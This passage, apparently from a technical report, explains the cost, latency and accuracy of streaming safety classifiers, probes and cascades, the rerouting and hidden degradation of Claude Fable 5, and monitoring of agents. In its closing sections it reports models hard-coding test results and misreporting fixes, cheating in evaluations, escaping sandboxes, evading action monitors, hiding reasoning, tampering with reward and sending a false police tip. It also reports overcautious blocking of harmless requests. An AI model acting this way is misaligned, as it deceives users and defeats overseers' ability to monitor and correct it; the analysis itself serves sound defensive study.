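The brackets mean rounding up, so a ratio of 2.5 gives two extra tokens.

They measured their classifiers on Nvidia H100 chips, next to two sizes of Llama 3. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, took 9.8 milliseconds per token, and the larger one, with 70 billion, took 99.2. The checks took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds:

| StreamGuard version | Time per check | Ratio with the 8B model | Ratio with the 70B model |
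|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 0.3B | 2.4 ms | 0.243 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 3.2 ms | 0.330 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 6.0 ms | 0.616 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 9.5 ms | 0.969 | 0.096 |

Every ratio is below 1, so all the classifiers keep up on average. The largest classifier has only 0.3 milliseconds to spare with the 8-billion-parameter model, so any irregularity in timing would make some of its decisions late.

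The formula for extra tokens gives too low a number when the ratio of the time per check to the time per token stays above 1. If the model writes a token every 10 milliseconds and a check takes 25, the ratio is 2.5. A monitor that checks every token separately finishes 40 checks while the model writes 100 tokens. It is then 60 tokens behind, rather than the two given by the formula, and the gap keeps growing.

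The monitor can avoid this by skipping ahead to the newest token whenever it finishes a check. If a harmful token appears just after a check starts, the monitor can't detect it until the next check ends, up to 50 milliseconds later. About four more tokens appear in that time. The monitor can also process several tokens in one pass, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

If the service instead holds each token until the monitor clears it, users see no unchecked text, but the response appears only as fast as the monitor can check it. In this example, a 160-token response would take 4 seconds instead of 1.6.

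A ratio below 1 means that the monitor doesn't slow the answer down, but it does not mean that the monitor is cheap. The 8-billion-parameter classifier keeps its own chip busy for 9.5 of every 9.8 milliseconds that the 8-billion-parameter model is writing, so it nearly doubles the hardware. The 1-billion-parameter classifier uses one chip for 3.2 milliseconds per token, while the 70-billion-parameter model uses two chips for 99.2 milliseconds, so there the monitor adds about 1.6%. (These are rough proportions, since a commercial service handles many responses at once on each chip.)

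### Cutting the cost with a cascade

The best public figures on computing cost come from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the company's 2026 work, the first classifiers of 2025 raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues then compared four later systems, setting the cost of the separate input and output-only classifiers at 100:

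| System | Relative cost | Traffic passed to the larger classifier | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output-only classifiers | 100 | no cascade | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | no cascade | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | about 10% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | about 5.5% | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier was harder to attack but cost 50% more, and a cascade was the main way to bring the cost down. In a cascade, a small classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. If the small classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the larger one costs c₂, and the small one passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

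c₁ + e · c₂

Anthropic's small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of the traffic. With the larger classifier's compute, c₂, set to 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for 77% of this average, so further savings had to come mostly from reducing the first stage's compute.

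The fall from 150 to 27.8 is a factor of 5.4, but the cascade accounts for a factor of only about 2.3. The rest came from newer models and more efficient software, so an operator who adds a cascade to an existing classifier should expect a smaller saving than the one in the table.

Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because the system checks a flagged exchange again instead of refusing it immediately. In the last system, out of a million exchanges, the probe passed about 55,000 to the larger classifier, and the system flagged about 500 for refusal. More than 99% of the exchanges the probe passed on were therefore not refused.

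The larger classifier can't catch attacks that the small first-stage classifier misses, because it only checks exchanges that the small one flags. If the small classifier flags 95% of attacks, the cascade can catch at most 95%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests.

The amount of computing a cascade needs also depends on the traffic. If a customer's employees asked about chemistry all day and the probe passed on half of their exchanges instead of 5.5%, the larger classifier would run nine times as often for that customer, and the relative cost would rise from 3.5 to about 32.

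Delay is uneven in the same way, because most users wait only for the first stage, if they wait at all. When an exchange goes past that stage, the service has to either hold the text until the larger classifier finishes or keep showing text that one classifier has already flagged as suspicious. The average delay can therefore be low even if the chemists wait longer.

### Why a probe costs almost nothing

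The last of Anthropic's systems uses a probe instead of the small classifier. The guarded model has already computed the activations, so the only added computation is the probe's weighted sum, which takes two operations per activation.

Cunningham and colleagues work through an example in which the guarded model has 27 billion parameters, 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that reads every layer needs

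2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token. That is 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe needs. By the same rule, the guarded model uses about 54 billion operations per token, so the classifier adds about 15% to the computation and the probe adds less than 0.001%.

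The compute figures that Anthropic reported agree with this estimate. If the probe uses no extra compute, the formula for a cascade gives 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055. The earlier cascade's 0.43 is 7.9 times as large, and the measured figures, 27.8 and 3.5, also differ by a factor of 7.9. Almost all of the remaining compute goes to running the larger classifier on 5.5% of the traffic.

Anthropic says that the complete system adds about 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4. The percentage depends on the guarded model as well as the monitor. The same larger classifier, running on the same share of traffic, would add about 5% if the guarded model cost a fifth as much to serve.

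The probe did nearly as well against recorded attacks as the larger classifier (a version of Claude Haiku 4.5), but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. These false alarms matter less in a first stage, where they only lead to some extra computation. When the larger classifier runs, the system combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier.

Using less computation did not visibly weaken the system. Paid attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The earlier cascade's rate would predict about 1.7, so the two systems may well be equally strong.

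The refusal rate rose slightly, from 0.036% to 0.050% of exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues measured the second figure in a "shadow deployment" in December 2025, when the system scored a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without blocking anything. Anthropic says the refusals counted in that test were of harmless requests, though a few may have been correct.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

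Google DeepMind developed probes for Gemini at about the same time. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings shaped the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. These probes are input classifiers that read one layer from the middle of the model, whereas Anthropic's read every layer.

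The alternative, having a language model judge each request, cost more than 10,000 times as much as a probe. To compare the two, the researchers used a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's mid-sized model, had a weighted error of 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the probe they selected. The difference was too small to justify running Flash on every request.

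They therefore built a cascade with two thresholds. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it immediately if the score is above the upper one. Flash judges only the requests in between. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the probe can't block anything by itself. Letting the probe flag the clearest cases saves little computation, since very high scores are rare in ordinary traffic, but it gives an immediate answer. However, nobody corrects the probe when a very high score is wrong.

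This cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the computing cost. The margins of error were wide and overlapped, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but the saving is too large to be due to chance. Kramár and colleagues give the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Either share would cost more than a fiftieth of running Flash on every request, unless the requests sent to Flash were shorter than average.

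A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole request missed 99% of attacks placed in very long texts, because a few suspicious tokens barely changed the average. Training another kind of probe directly on long texts solved this problem but took 22 times as much computing as training on short ones, since the activations for requests of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the chips' memory. The researchers instead selected a probe that averages its scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. After training only on short texts, it missed 3% of the attacks in long ones.

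Kramár and colleagues also show that a more elaborate probe can stay cheap while a model is writing. Their "attention" probes give each token a value v and a weight based on a score s, so that the tokens that matter most count most:

probe score = Σ exp(s_j) · v_j / Σ exp(s_j)

Each new token adds one term to the top sum and one to the bottom, so the probe can keep two running totals instead of recalculating both sums. The computation per token then stays the same however long the response becomes. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the probe updates each total 1,000 times. Recalculating at every token would mean adding 1 + 2 + … + 1,000, or about 500,000, terms for each sum.

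### OpenAI's topic filter

The first tier of OpenAI's cascade for biological risks decides whether the content is related to biology. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of this tier as "a fast, topical classifier model". A classifier that uses more computing power then runs only on the biology-related content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model's safety measures as similar to those of earlier models in the series, so this design was probably still in use in March 2026.

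The first tier only has to recognise a topic, which is easier than recognising harm because it doesn't require judging the user's intent. It should therefore miss few open requests about dangerous biology, even when the user's stated purpose sounds innocent. It is more vulnerable to attacks that hide the topic, such as those in which Anthropic's attackers had a model refer to chemicals as food flavourings. Anthropic trained its first stage to detect harmful exchanges, including jailbreaks, partly to catch such disguises.

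The operator also has more control over the amount of computing with a probe than with a topic filter. Anthropic can raise the probe's threshold if too many exchanges reach the larger classifier. With a topic filter, the share that reaches it depends mostly on what users talk about. If 5% of conversations concerned biology, to use an invented figure, the larger classifier would have to process about 50,000 exchanges in every million, including homework questions on cell division. On a service for biologists, it would have to process nearly every exchange, and the cascade would save almost no computing.

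## What it costs to interrupt a response

A flag affects the user only when the service acts on it. The service can respond in several ways, and its choice largely determines how much harm a mistaken flag does.

| Response to a flag | What the user has already seen | What a mistaken flag costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse before the answer starts | Nothing | The whole answer |
| Stop midway | Everything released before the stop | The rest of the answer, and perhaps the use of the first part |
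| Withdraw text already shown | The text that then disappears | The whole answer, including parts the user was relying on |
| Pass the request to another model | Nothing, or the first model's opening | Some delay and possibly a worse answer |
| Pause for a slower check | Everything released before the pause | A wait, if the second check clears the text |
| Record the flag and carry on | The whole answer | Nothing at first, but perhaps a review of the user's conversation |

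An early refusal at least makes clear what happened. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that its API, through which other companies' software uses its models, returns an empty answer with the category of suspected harm. Anthropic charges for early refusals in some categories, including biology, to discourage people from probing its safeguards at scale, but it doesn't charge for them in cybersecurity. It charges in the categories where it measures few false positives, so most users it wrongly refuses aren't charged.

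Stopping a response midway leaves the user with a fragment. Anthropic tells developers to discard the fragment but charges for it. At the launch price of Claude Fable 5 ($10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens), stopping 2,000 tokens into an answer about a 50,000-token document would cost 60 cents. A fragment can also mislead. If an answer about a medicine stops after the dose but before the list of people who shouldn't take it, the user might be better off with no answer.

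Stopping a response can also affect later questions. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or reword the message that led to the refusal, or to clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals will continue.

Withdrawing text works better for some harms than for others. OpenAI warns that rule-breaking text may appear briefly during streaming before its toolkit reacts. Removing an insult limits how long the user sees it, but someone who wanted a dangerous formula may already have copied it. After a false alarm, a harmless user sees a useful answer disappear.

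A pause is the mildest visible response, because a second check can correct the first before the user loses anything. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes this arrangement for Claude Opus 5, where a probe makes the first check. If the operator only records the flag, as in Anthropic's self-assessment, the user gets the full answer even when the flag is correct. But an attacker who is immediately and visibly blocked also learns that the attempt failed.

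### Text that arrives after the stop

Even when a classifier flags the right token, harmful text can still reach the user if the software is slow to stop the response. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack their classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. The software error mentioned in the first section let participants receive up to 128 tokens after a flag.

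A stopped answer can contain up to 128 tokens of flagged material, or roughly 100 English words, which is enough for several steps of a procedure. If an attacker could also get the model to resume where each answer stopped, ten stopped answers could yield up to 1,280 tokens of it.

A test of the classifier alone would have counted these answers as successes, because the score crossed the threshold when it should have. To find the leak, a tester has to record the tokens that reach the user and compare the last one with the token that triggered the flag. The tester also needs to repeat the test for each product and under heavy traffic, since buffering may vary with both. Sharma and colleagues concluded that red-teaming should cover the deployment infrastructure as well as the classifiers. Classifier scores also could not have revealed Anthropic's later accident with outside contractors, in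 which one setting switched off the blocking of biological content.

The developer's own software can fail too. A refusal from Anthropic's API arrives as a successful response, so a developer who only watches for errors will miss it. Refused requests in a batch also count as successes. An application that doesn't check why the text ended could present half an answer as a complete one.

### Rerouting in Claude Fable 5

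Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened, and argued that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal from Fable. It said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch.

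Rerouting suits harms that depend on a model's ability. If Fable can help with a cyberattack in ways that Opus can't, sending the request to Opus removes the extra danger while still giving a harmless user an answer. It also justifies a lower threshold. Let m be the cost of letting Fable answer a harmful request, h the harm done if the older model answers it, and c the cost of rerouting a harmless user. Rerouting is better than allowing the request when the probability of harm is above

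c / (c + m − h)

In the invented example from the first section, a miss did 5 units of harm and a wrong block did 1, so blocking made sense when the chance that a response was harmful exceeded one in six. If a wrong rerouting does only 0.2 units of harm and the older model does none, the threshold falls to 0.2 / 5.2, or about 4%. If the older model's answer does 1 unit of harm, the threshold is 4.8%. An operator who uses these lower thresholds will make many more mistakes, but each will do less harm.

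Anthropic set the classifiers to also block requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin" and says the margin was much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic chose at launch to reroute most requests.

The handover depends on when the flag comes. If it comes before any output, the user waits for the first model's failed attempt as well as the second model's start. If it comes midway through a streamed answer, the second model continues from the text already on the screen. If the service isn't streaming, the second model starts again without seeing the first model's attempt. Amazon Bedrock lets developers choose between continuing and starting again. Continuing saves the user from reading a new opening, but the second model then has to build on text that may already be harmful.

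One flag can also affect the rest of a conversation. If a developer has turned on automatic fallback, Anthropic's API sends later requests in that conversation directly to the model that took over, for about an hour. This avoids paying for repeated refusals, but if the flag was a mistake, harmless follow-up questions also go to the weaker model.

### Complaints from researchers

Security researchers complained within a day of the launch of Anthropic's Fable. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force said that it rejected anything tangentially related to cybersecurity, even a request to read a blog post (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*). A Ukrainian version of the same report (Сизов, 2026, *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*) also quotes the security veteran Matt Suiche, who said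 that a request for secure code led to a downgrade. He suspected that the system reacted to keywords, but he also found the caution understandable.

Anthropic later published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block, and it supports Suiche's complaint. Anthropic classes secure coding and debugging as benign and says any blocks on such requests are likely to be false positives. It also admits to blocking a large fraction of "low-risk dual use" requests, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other models can already find.

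In biology, the developers intended the classifier to reroute some harmless questions, so much of what users experienced as error was deliberate. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes Fable switching to Opus when a reporter asked how misinformation about cancer spreads and what types of cancer there are. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the word "cancer" alone was enough to trigger the switch, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*.

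Even if only 5% of sessions are rerouted, specialists could find the product almost unusable. Suppose biologists and security experts account for 4% of sessions, and 90% of their sessions are rerouted, compared with 1% of everyone else's. The overall rate is then about 4.6%. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused test prompts or passed them to Opus. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the switching rate was 100%.

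Rerouting did not always noticeably reduce quality. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) was switched to Opus while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, thought Opus's work was good, and said they knew about the switch only from the notice. These accounts all come from people who chose to post or whom reporters chose to quote, so they show what can go wrong but not how the typical user reacts.

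### The safeguard users could not see

Fable also had a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic described in the model's 319-page system card but left out of the launch announcement. When the safeguard detected work on building frontier language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them, the service kept using Fable but made it less effective without telling the user. Its methods included changing the prompt and the model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

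A deliberately weakened answer can harm a wrongly flagged user more than a refusal, because the user may spend days acting on the poor answer instead of trying another tool. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that users can't report false positives they don't know about, so the company loses the complaints that had helped it improve earlier classifiers.

The harm also extends beyond the 0.03%. The same post describes safety researchers who couldn't tell whether their work would set off the safeguard, so they were reluctant to use Fable at all. When a flag may be hidden, researchers have reason to doubt every answer in the field, whereas a visible flag makes only the flagged answer less useful.

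*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions to the hidden limit. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling". Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert was much less critical of the visible filters, which he found frustrating but within Anthropic's rights.

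Anthropic conceded within about a day. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and said the company would make the safeguard visible. The spokesperson also warned of more false positives while Anthropic refined its classifiers. Work on frontier models is now a named category in the API's refusals, and Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that harmless machine-learning work can trigger this refusal.

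### What Anthropic changed

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable after Amazon researchers reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

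The benefit of this classifier is doubtful. The requests it blocked went to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable had found in the Amazon report. An attacker could therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards blocked the request. Meanwhile, programmers with ordinary bugs lost access to Fable, the better model.

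In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. By then, the fallback for biology was the newer Claude Opus 5. Everyday health questions and much clinical work could now stay with Fable, but virology, toxicology and molecular design could not. The company therefore said Fable was still not usable for professional biology research.

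With a further update that accompanied Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic told users of its programming tool, Claude Code, to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session (*Made with Fable 5.1*). Anthropic now allowed Fable to look for software vulnerabilities, but still rerouted requests for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and for writing exploits. Part of the reduction came from this policy change, so the 60% doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

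For the remaining specialists, Anthropic offers a version with looser safeguards to people and organisations it has vetted. OpenAI does something similar for biology. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" and offers selected institutions a less restricted service. Vetting provides information about who is asking, which the classifier lacks, but it does little for a student or an independent researcher whose institution isn't on the list.

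### Interrupting an agent

When a service stops a chat answer, the user is left with an incomplete answer, but when it stops an agent, the actions the agent has already taken stay in effect. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's website to a new server. It has copied the files and deleted the originals, but has not yet pointed the web address at the new server. If a line in a security setting triggers a false alarm and the service stops the agent at this point, the shop's customers will get an error page until somebody notices and fixes the problem.

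An interruption may go unnoticed for a while. In Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle. The field that records why the turn ended can have the same value as after a normal finish, so Anthropic tells developers to check a second field.

Passing the task to another model lets the work continue, but the second model gets an incomplete record. It receives the text that the first model wrote in the interrupted turn, but not the reasoning. Developers also have to remove any unfinished request to use a tool that runs on their own systems. If their software carries out such requests as soon as they arrive, the first model may have deleted a file, and the second would have no record of the deletion. The second model is also weaker, and Anthropic says that Fable's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task.

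Anthropic's benchmark results give some idea of how much interruptions lower a model's scores. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened, however much of it they had already done. In most of the other tests, an Opus model finished the task when the safeguards intervened. On the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Some of that gap may be chance, but it is about as large as one would expect if a weaker model had taken over a minority of the tasks.

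If the agent continues during a slow check, it may do harm before the check finishes. A correct verdict is of little use two seconds after the agent has transferred money to a fraudster. But long tasks give a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm, so stopping the agent at every doubtful score would leave a lot of work unfinished.

An operator can reduce both problems by applying the strictest checks to actions instead of text. The agent can read files and draft messages while a check runs in the background, then wait for the result before it sends, pays or deletes anything. If a task has 100 steps, five of them irreversible, and each check takes two seconds, waiting at every step adds 200 seconds, while waiting only at the irreversible steps adds 10.

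Irreversible actions aren't always obvious. Saving a draft is harmless unless another program automatically emails every file in the draft's folder. Reading a password changes nothing on the computer, but the agent can't unread it and might include it in a later message.

The order of the steps matters too. The agent moving the website could redirect the address and confirm that the new site works before asking to delete the old files. If the monitor then stopped it by mistake, the shop would have a working website and some old files left to delete.

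## Detecting misaligned behaviour at each stage

Most of the classifiers described so far look for users who want dangerous help. Misaligned behaviour, like the deleted software test in the first section, can follow an innocent request. The model may cheat, misreport what it did or exceed its permissions, and most of the evidence a monitor can use comes after the request.

### One coding task from start to finish

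Suppose a company's billing software gives the wrong due date for invoices issued on 29 February. It fails one of its 40 tests, which checks that an invoice issued on 29 February 2028 is due on 30 March. A user asks a coding agent to fix the bug so that all the tests pass, without changing the tests. The agent adds a line that returns 30 March whenever the issue date is 29 February 2028, instead of correcting the calculation. The test now passes, but the software will still give the wrong due date for invoices issued on 29 February 2032.

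The request shows a monitor what the user wants and has forbidden, but it gives no information about which fix the agent will choose.

Many models then write out their reasoning before they act. This agent might write that a proper fix would involve six files and that returning the expected date would be quicker. That is a warning sign, but an honest agent might write the same sentence and then reject the idea.

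The next evidence is the unfinished code. A condition for one date looks odd, but programmers sometimes handle 29 February separately, so a monitor that stops the agent at this line may interrupt a legitimate fix. Once the function is complete, the special case looks much more suspicious because the faulty calculation is still there.

The agent saves the file and runs the tests, and all 40 pass. A monitor that can run code could now try 29 February 2032 and get the wrong date. That result is better evidence than anything in the reasoning, because the monitor doesn't have to guess what the agent intended.

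Finally, the agent tells the user that all the tests pass, which is true, and that it has corrected the leap-year calculation, which is false. An earlier check could have predicted the false claim but not detected it, because the agent had not yet made it. If the agent had admitted to the shortcut, the user could have rejected the work and lost only some time.

Waiting for the final report does little harm here, as long as nobody has deployed the new code. If the agent could also send the invoices, the final report would come too late.

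### What the request can still show

A monitor can't tell from a request whether the model will cheat, but some models and tasks are riskier than others. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into simulated systems. The rules limit what the model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested broke the rules some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system outside the exercise. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, so an operator has to measure a model's cheating rate rather than infer it from the model's general ability.

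Impossible tasks seem especially risky. AISI accidentally made one test unsolvable, and the model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, setting off a security alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that agents often look for other routes when they can't complete a task, and tells outside testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution. A monitor could watch such tasks more closely, but recognising that a bug has no honest fix may be as hard as trying to fix it.

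The request is also the standard for judging everything that follows. For example, whether editing a test counts as cheating or routine work depends on whether the user forbade it or asked for it. Anthropic therefore tells testers to give the monitor the scope of the exercise. It also advises them to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), which may be false.

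### Written reasoning

Monitors usually do better when they can read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitoring the reasoning worked better than monitoring actions alone in practical settings, and OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, describes the advantage as potentially large. *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

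Reasoning can also give a much earlier warning, whereas streaming classifiers for misuse gain a few sentences at best. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their sandboxes (isolated test environments) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the system was not running at the time, and it is easier to pick out the relevant warning once the outcome is known.

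In AISI's tests, models often wrote nothing about cheating before they cheated. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for each action how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action that broke the rules. Other models explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

The absence of a warning sign is therefore weak evidence that the agent behaved. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent cheats on 2% of tasks, and that its reasoning contains a warning sign in 1% of honest runs because it considers a shortcut and rejects it. The value of reading the reasoning then depends on how often a cheating agent reveals itself:

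| Cheating runs with a warning sign | Chance of cheating if there is a sign | Chance of cheating if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 51% | about 1.0% |
| 10% | about 17% | about 1.8% |

If half of cheating runs contain a sign of cheating, finding no sign about halves the probability that a run involved cheating. If only a tenth do, finding no sign barely changes that probability, and five out of six flags are false alarms. So when a model writes less about its misconduct, the monitor misses more cases and its flags become less reliable.

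*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (November 2026) draws on earlier work to give two reasons why a monitor may find incriminating reasoning. The model may need to write its reasoning down to complete the task, or it may tend to do so even when it doesn't need to. The paper and other recent work suggest that monitors can rely less on either the need or the tendency.

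Models can solve increasingly hard problems without writing any working. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests of this ability in mathematics. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to how well the base model predicts text and to some changes in architecture, so it will probably keep growing as models improve, without anyone aiming for it.

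In the billing example, a programmer could decide to return the expected date in a few seconds. Older models could presumably make that decision without writing anything too, so monitors looking for simple shortcuts have always depended on the model's habit of writing out its reasoning. The new results matter more for misconduct that takes planning, like the break-in at Hugging Face.

Those habits may be changing too. When AISI instructed models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that the AISI report has no data on how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. The OpenAI study found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase models' control over their reasoning. This partly reverses an earlier, more reassuring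 OpenAI finding that models controlled their reasoning poorly and that their control fell with more training after the initial stage.

Greater control does not necessarily make reasoning less revealing, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) treats the connection as an open question. The November paper provides some evidence of a connection: training models to adopt apparently harmless personas made their reasoning less useful to monitors, even though the models weren't trained to conceal anything. These models were built for the experiment, so it isn't clear how often ordinary training has the same effect.

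Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI says this was unintentional, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring models' thoughts to keep getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than the researchers anticipated.

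Developers can also damage this source of evidence by mistake. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. The company tries hard to avoid this, because a model rewarded or penalised for its reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing.

### Predicting behaviour from reasoning and activations

A model's reasoning and activations both exist before it acts, so a monitor can use them to predict what it will do. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method for training models to keep as much information as possible about the coming output in their written reasoning. On three benchmarks, the method improved predictions of safety-related behaviour, both by monitors that read the reasoning and by probes that read the activations. It also largely restored the monitorability of models that other training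 had made hard to monitor. If the method works on the largest models, developers may be able to use it to slow or reverse the decline in monitorability.

As with misuse, a monitor that acts on forecasts can stop a model that would have done nothing wrong. AISI quotes models that considered cheating and held back, as well as models that went ahead. Stopping every agent at the first mention of a shortcut would interrupt both. It makes more sense to treat that mention as a reason to check the next action carefully.

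Activations might reveal misconduct that the model never writes about, but researchers have less experience using them to detect misconduct than to detect misuse. After the Hugging Face incident, the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry found no sign in the published reports that anyone had examined the model's activations, during the incident or afterwards. He also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggled with long reasoning and agentic behaviour.

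Misaligned behaviour is hard to detect partly because training examples are hard to collect. A developer can have a model write thousands of harmful exchanges about chemical weapons, but has to catch or provoke genuine misconduct. Anthropic provoked it by training a model on 80 flawed tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had judged open to cheating. The model broke out of simulated sandboxes and tampered with its own reward. Such a model could supply many examples for training a probe, but the probe might learn the peculiarities of that one deliberately damaged model.

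### Actions

Monitors that judged actions did very well in Pramod and colleagues' prompt-injection experiment, where they only had to recognise whether the agent had obeyed a planted instruction. Judging is harder when the monitor has to work out the purpose of a series of actions.

AISI told models to try to leave simulated sandboxes while a monitor read only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

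The 45% figure counts only attempts that succeeded and went undetected. A model that never escapes would score zero even if the monitor caught nothing, so part of the rise may reflect better escaping rather than worse monitoring. The models were also acting on instructions, with their safeguards switched off, so the result does not show how often they would try to escape on their own.

Some harmful actions look routine. In October 2026, Anthropic described a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled it in, claiming to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The page did not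 describe the killer.

A record of this run would show an agent typing a few polite sentences into a public form. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and sending anything destructive, but not filling in forms. A monitor that checked only for breaches of those rules might well have allowed the tip to be sent. To recognise the harm, the monitor would have had to detect that the model was claiming to be a witness and could not have been one.

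The other cases in Anthropic's account are easier to judge. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) mentions agents that submitted a federal form after being told not to, and that used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. For the federal form, a monitor could compare the action with the instructions. For the website, it would have to know that the data normally cost money, which the page may show but the user's request probably doesn't.

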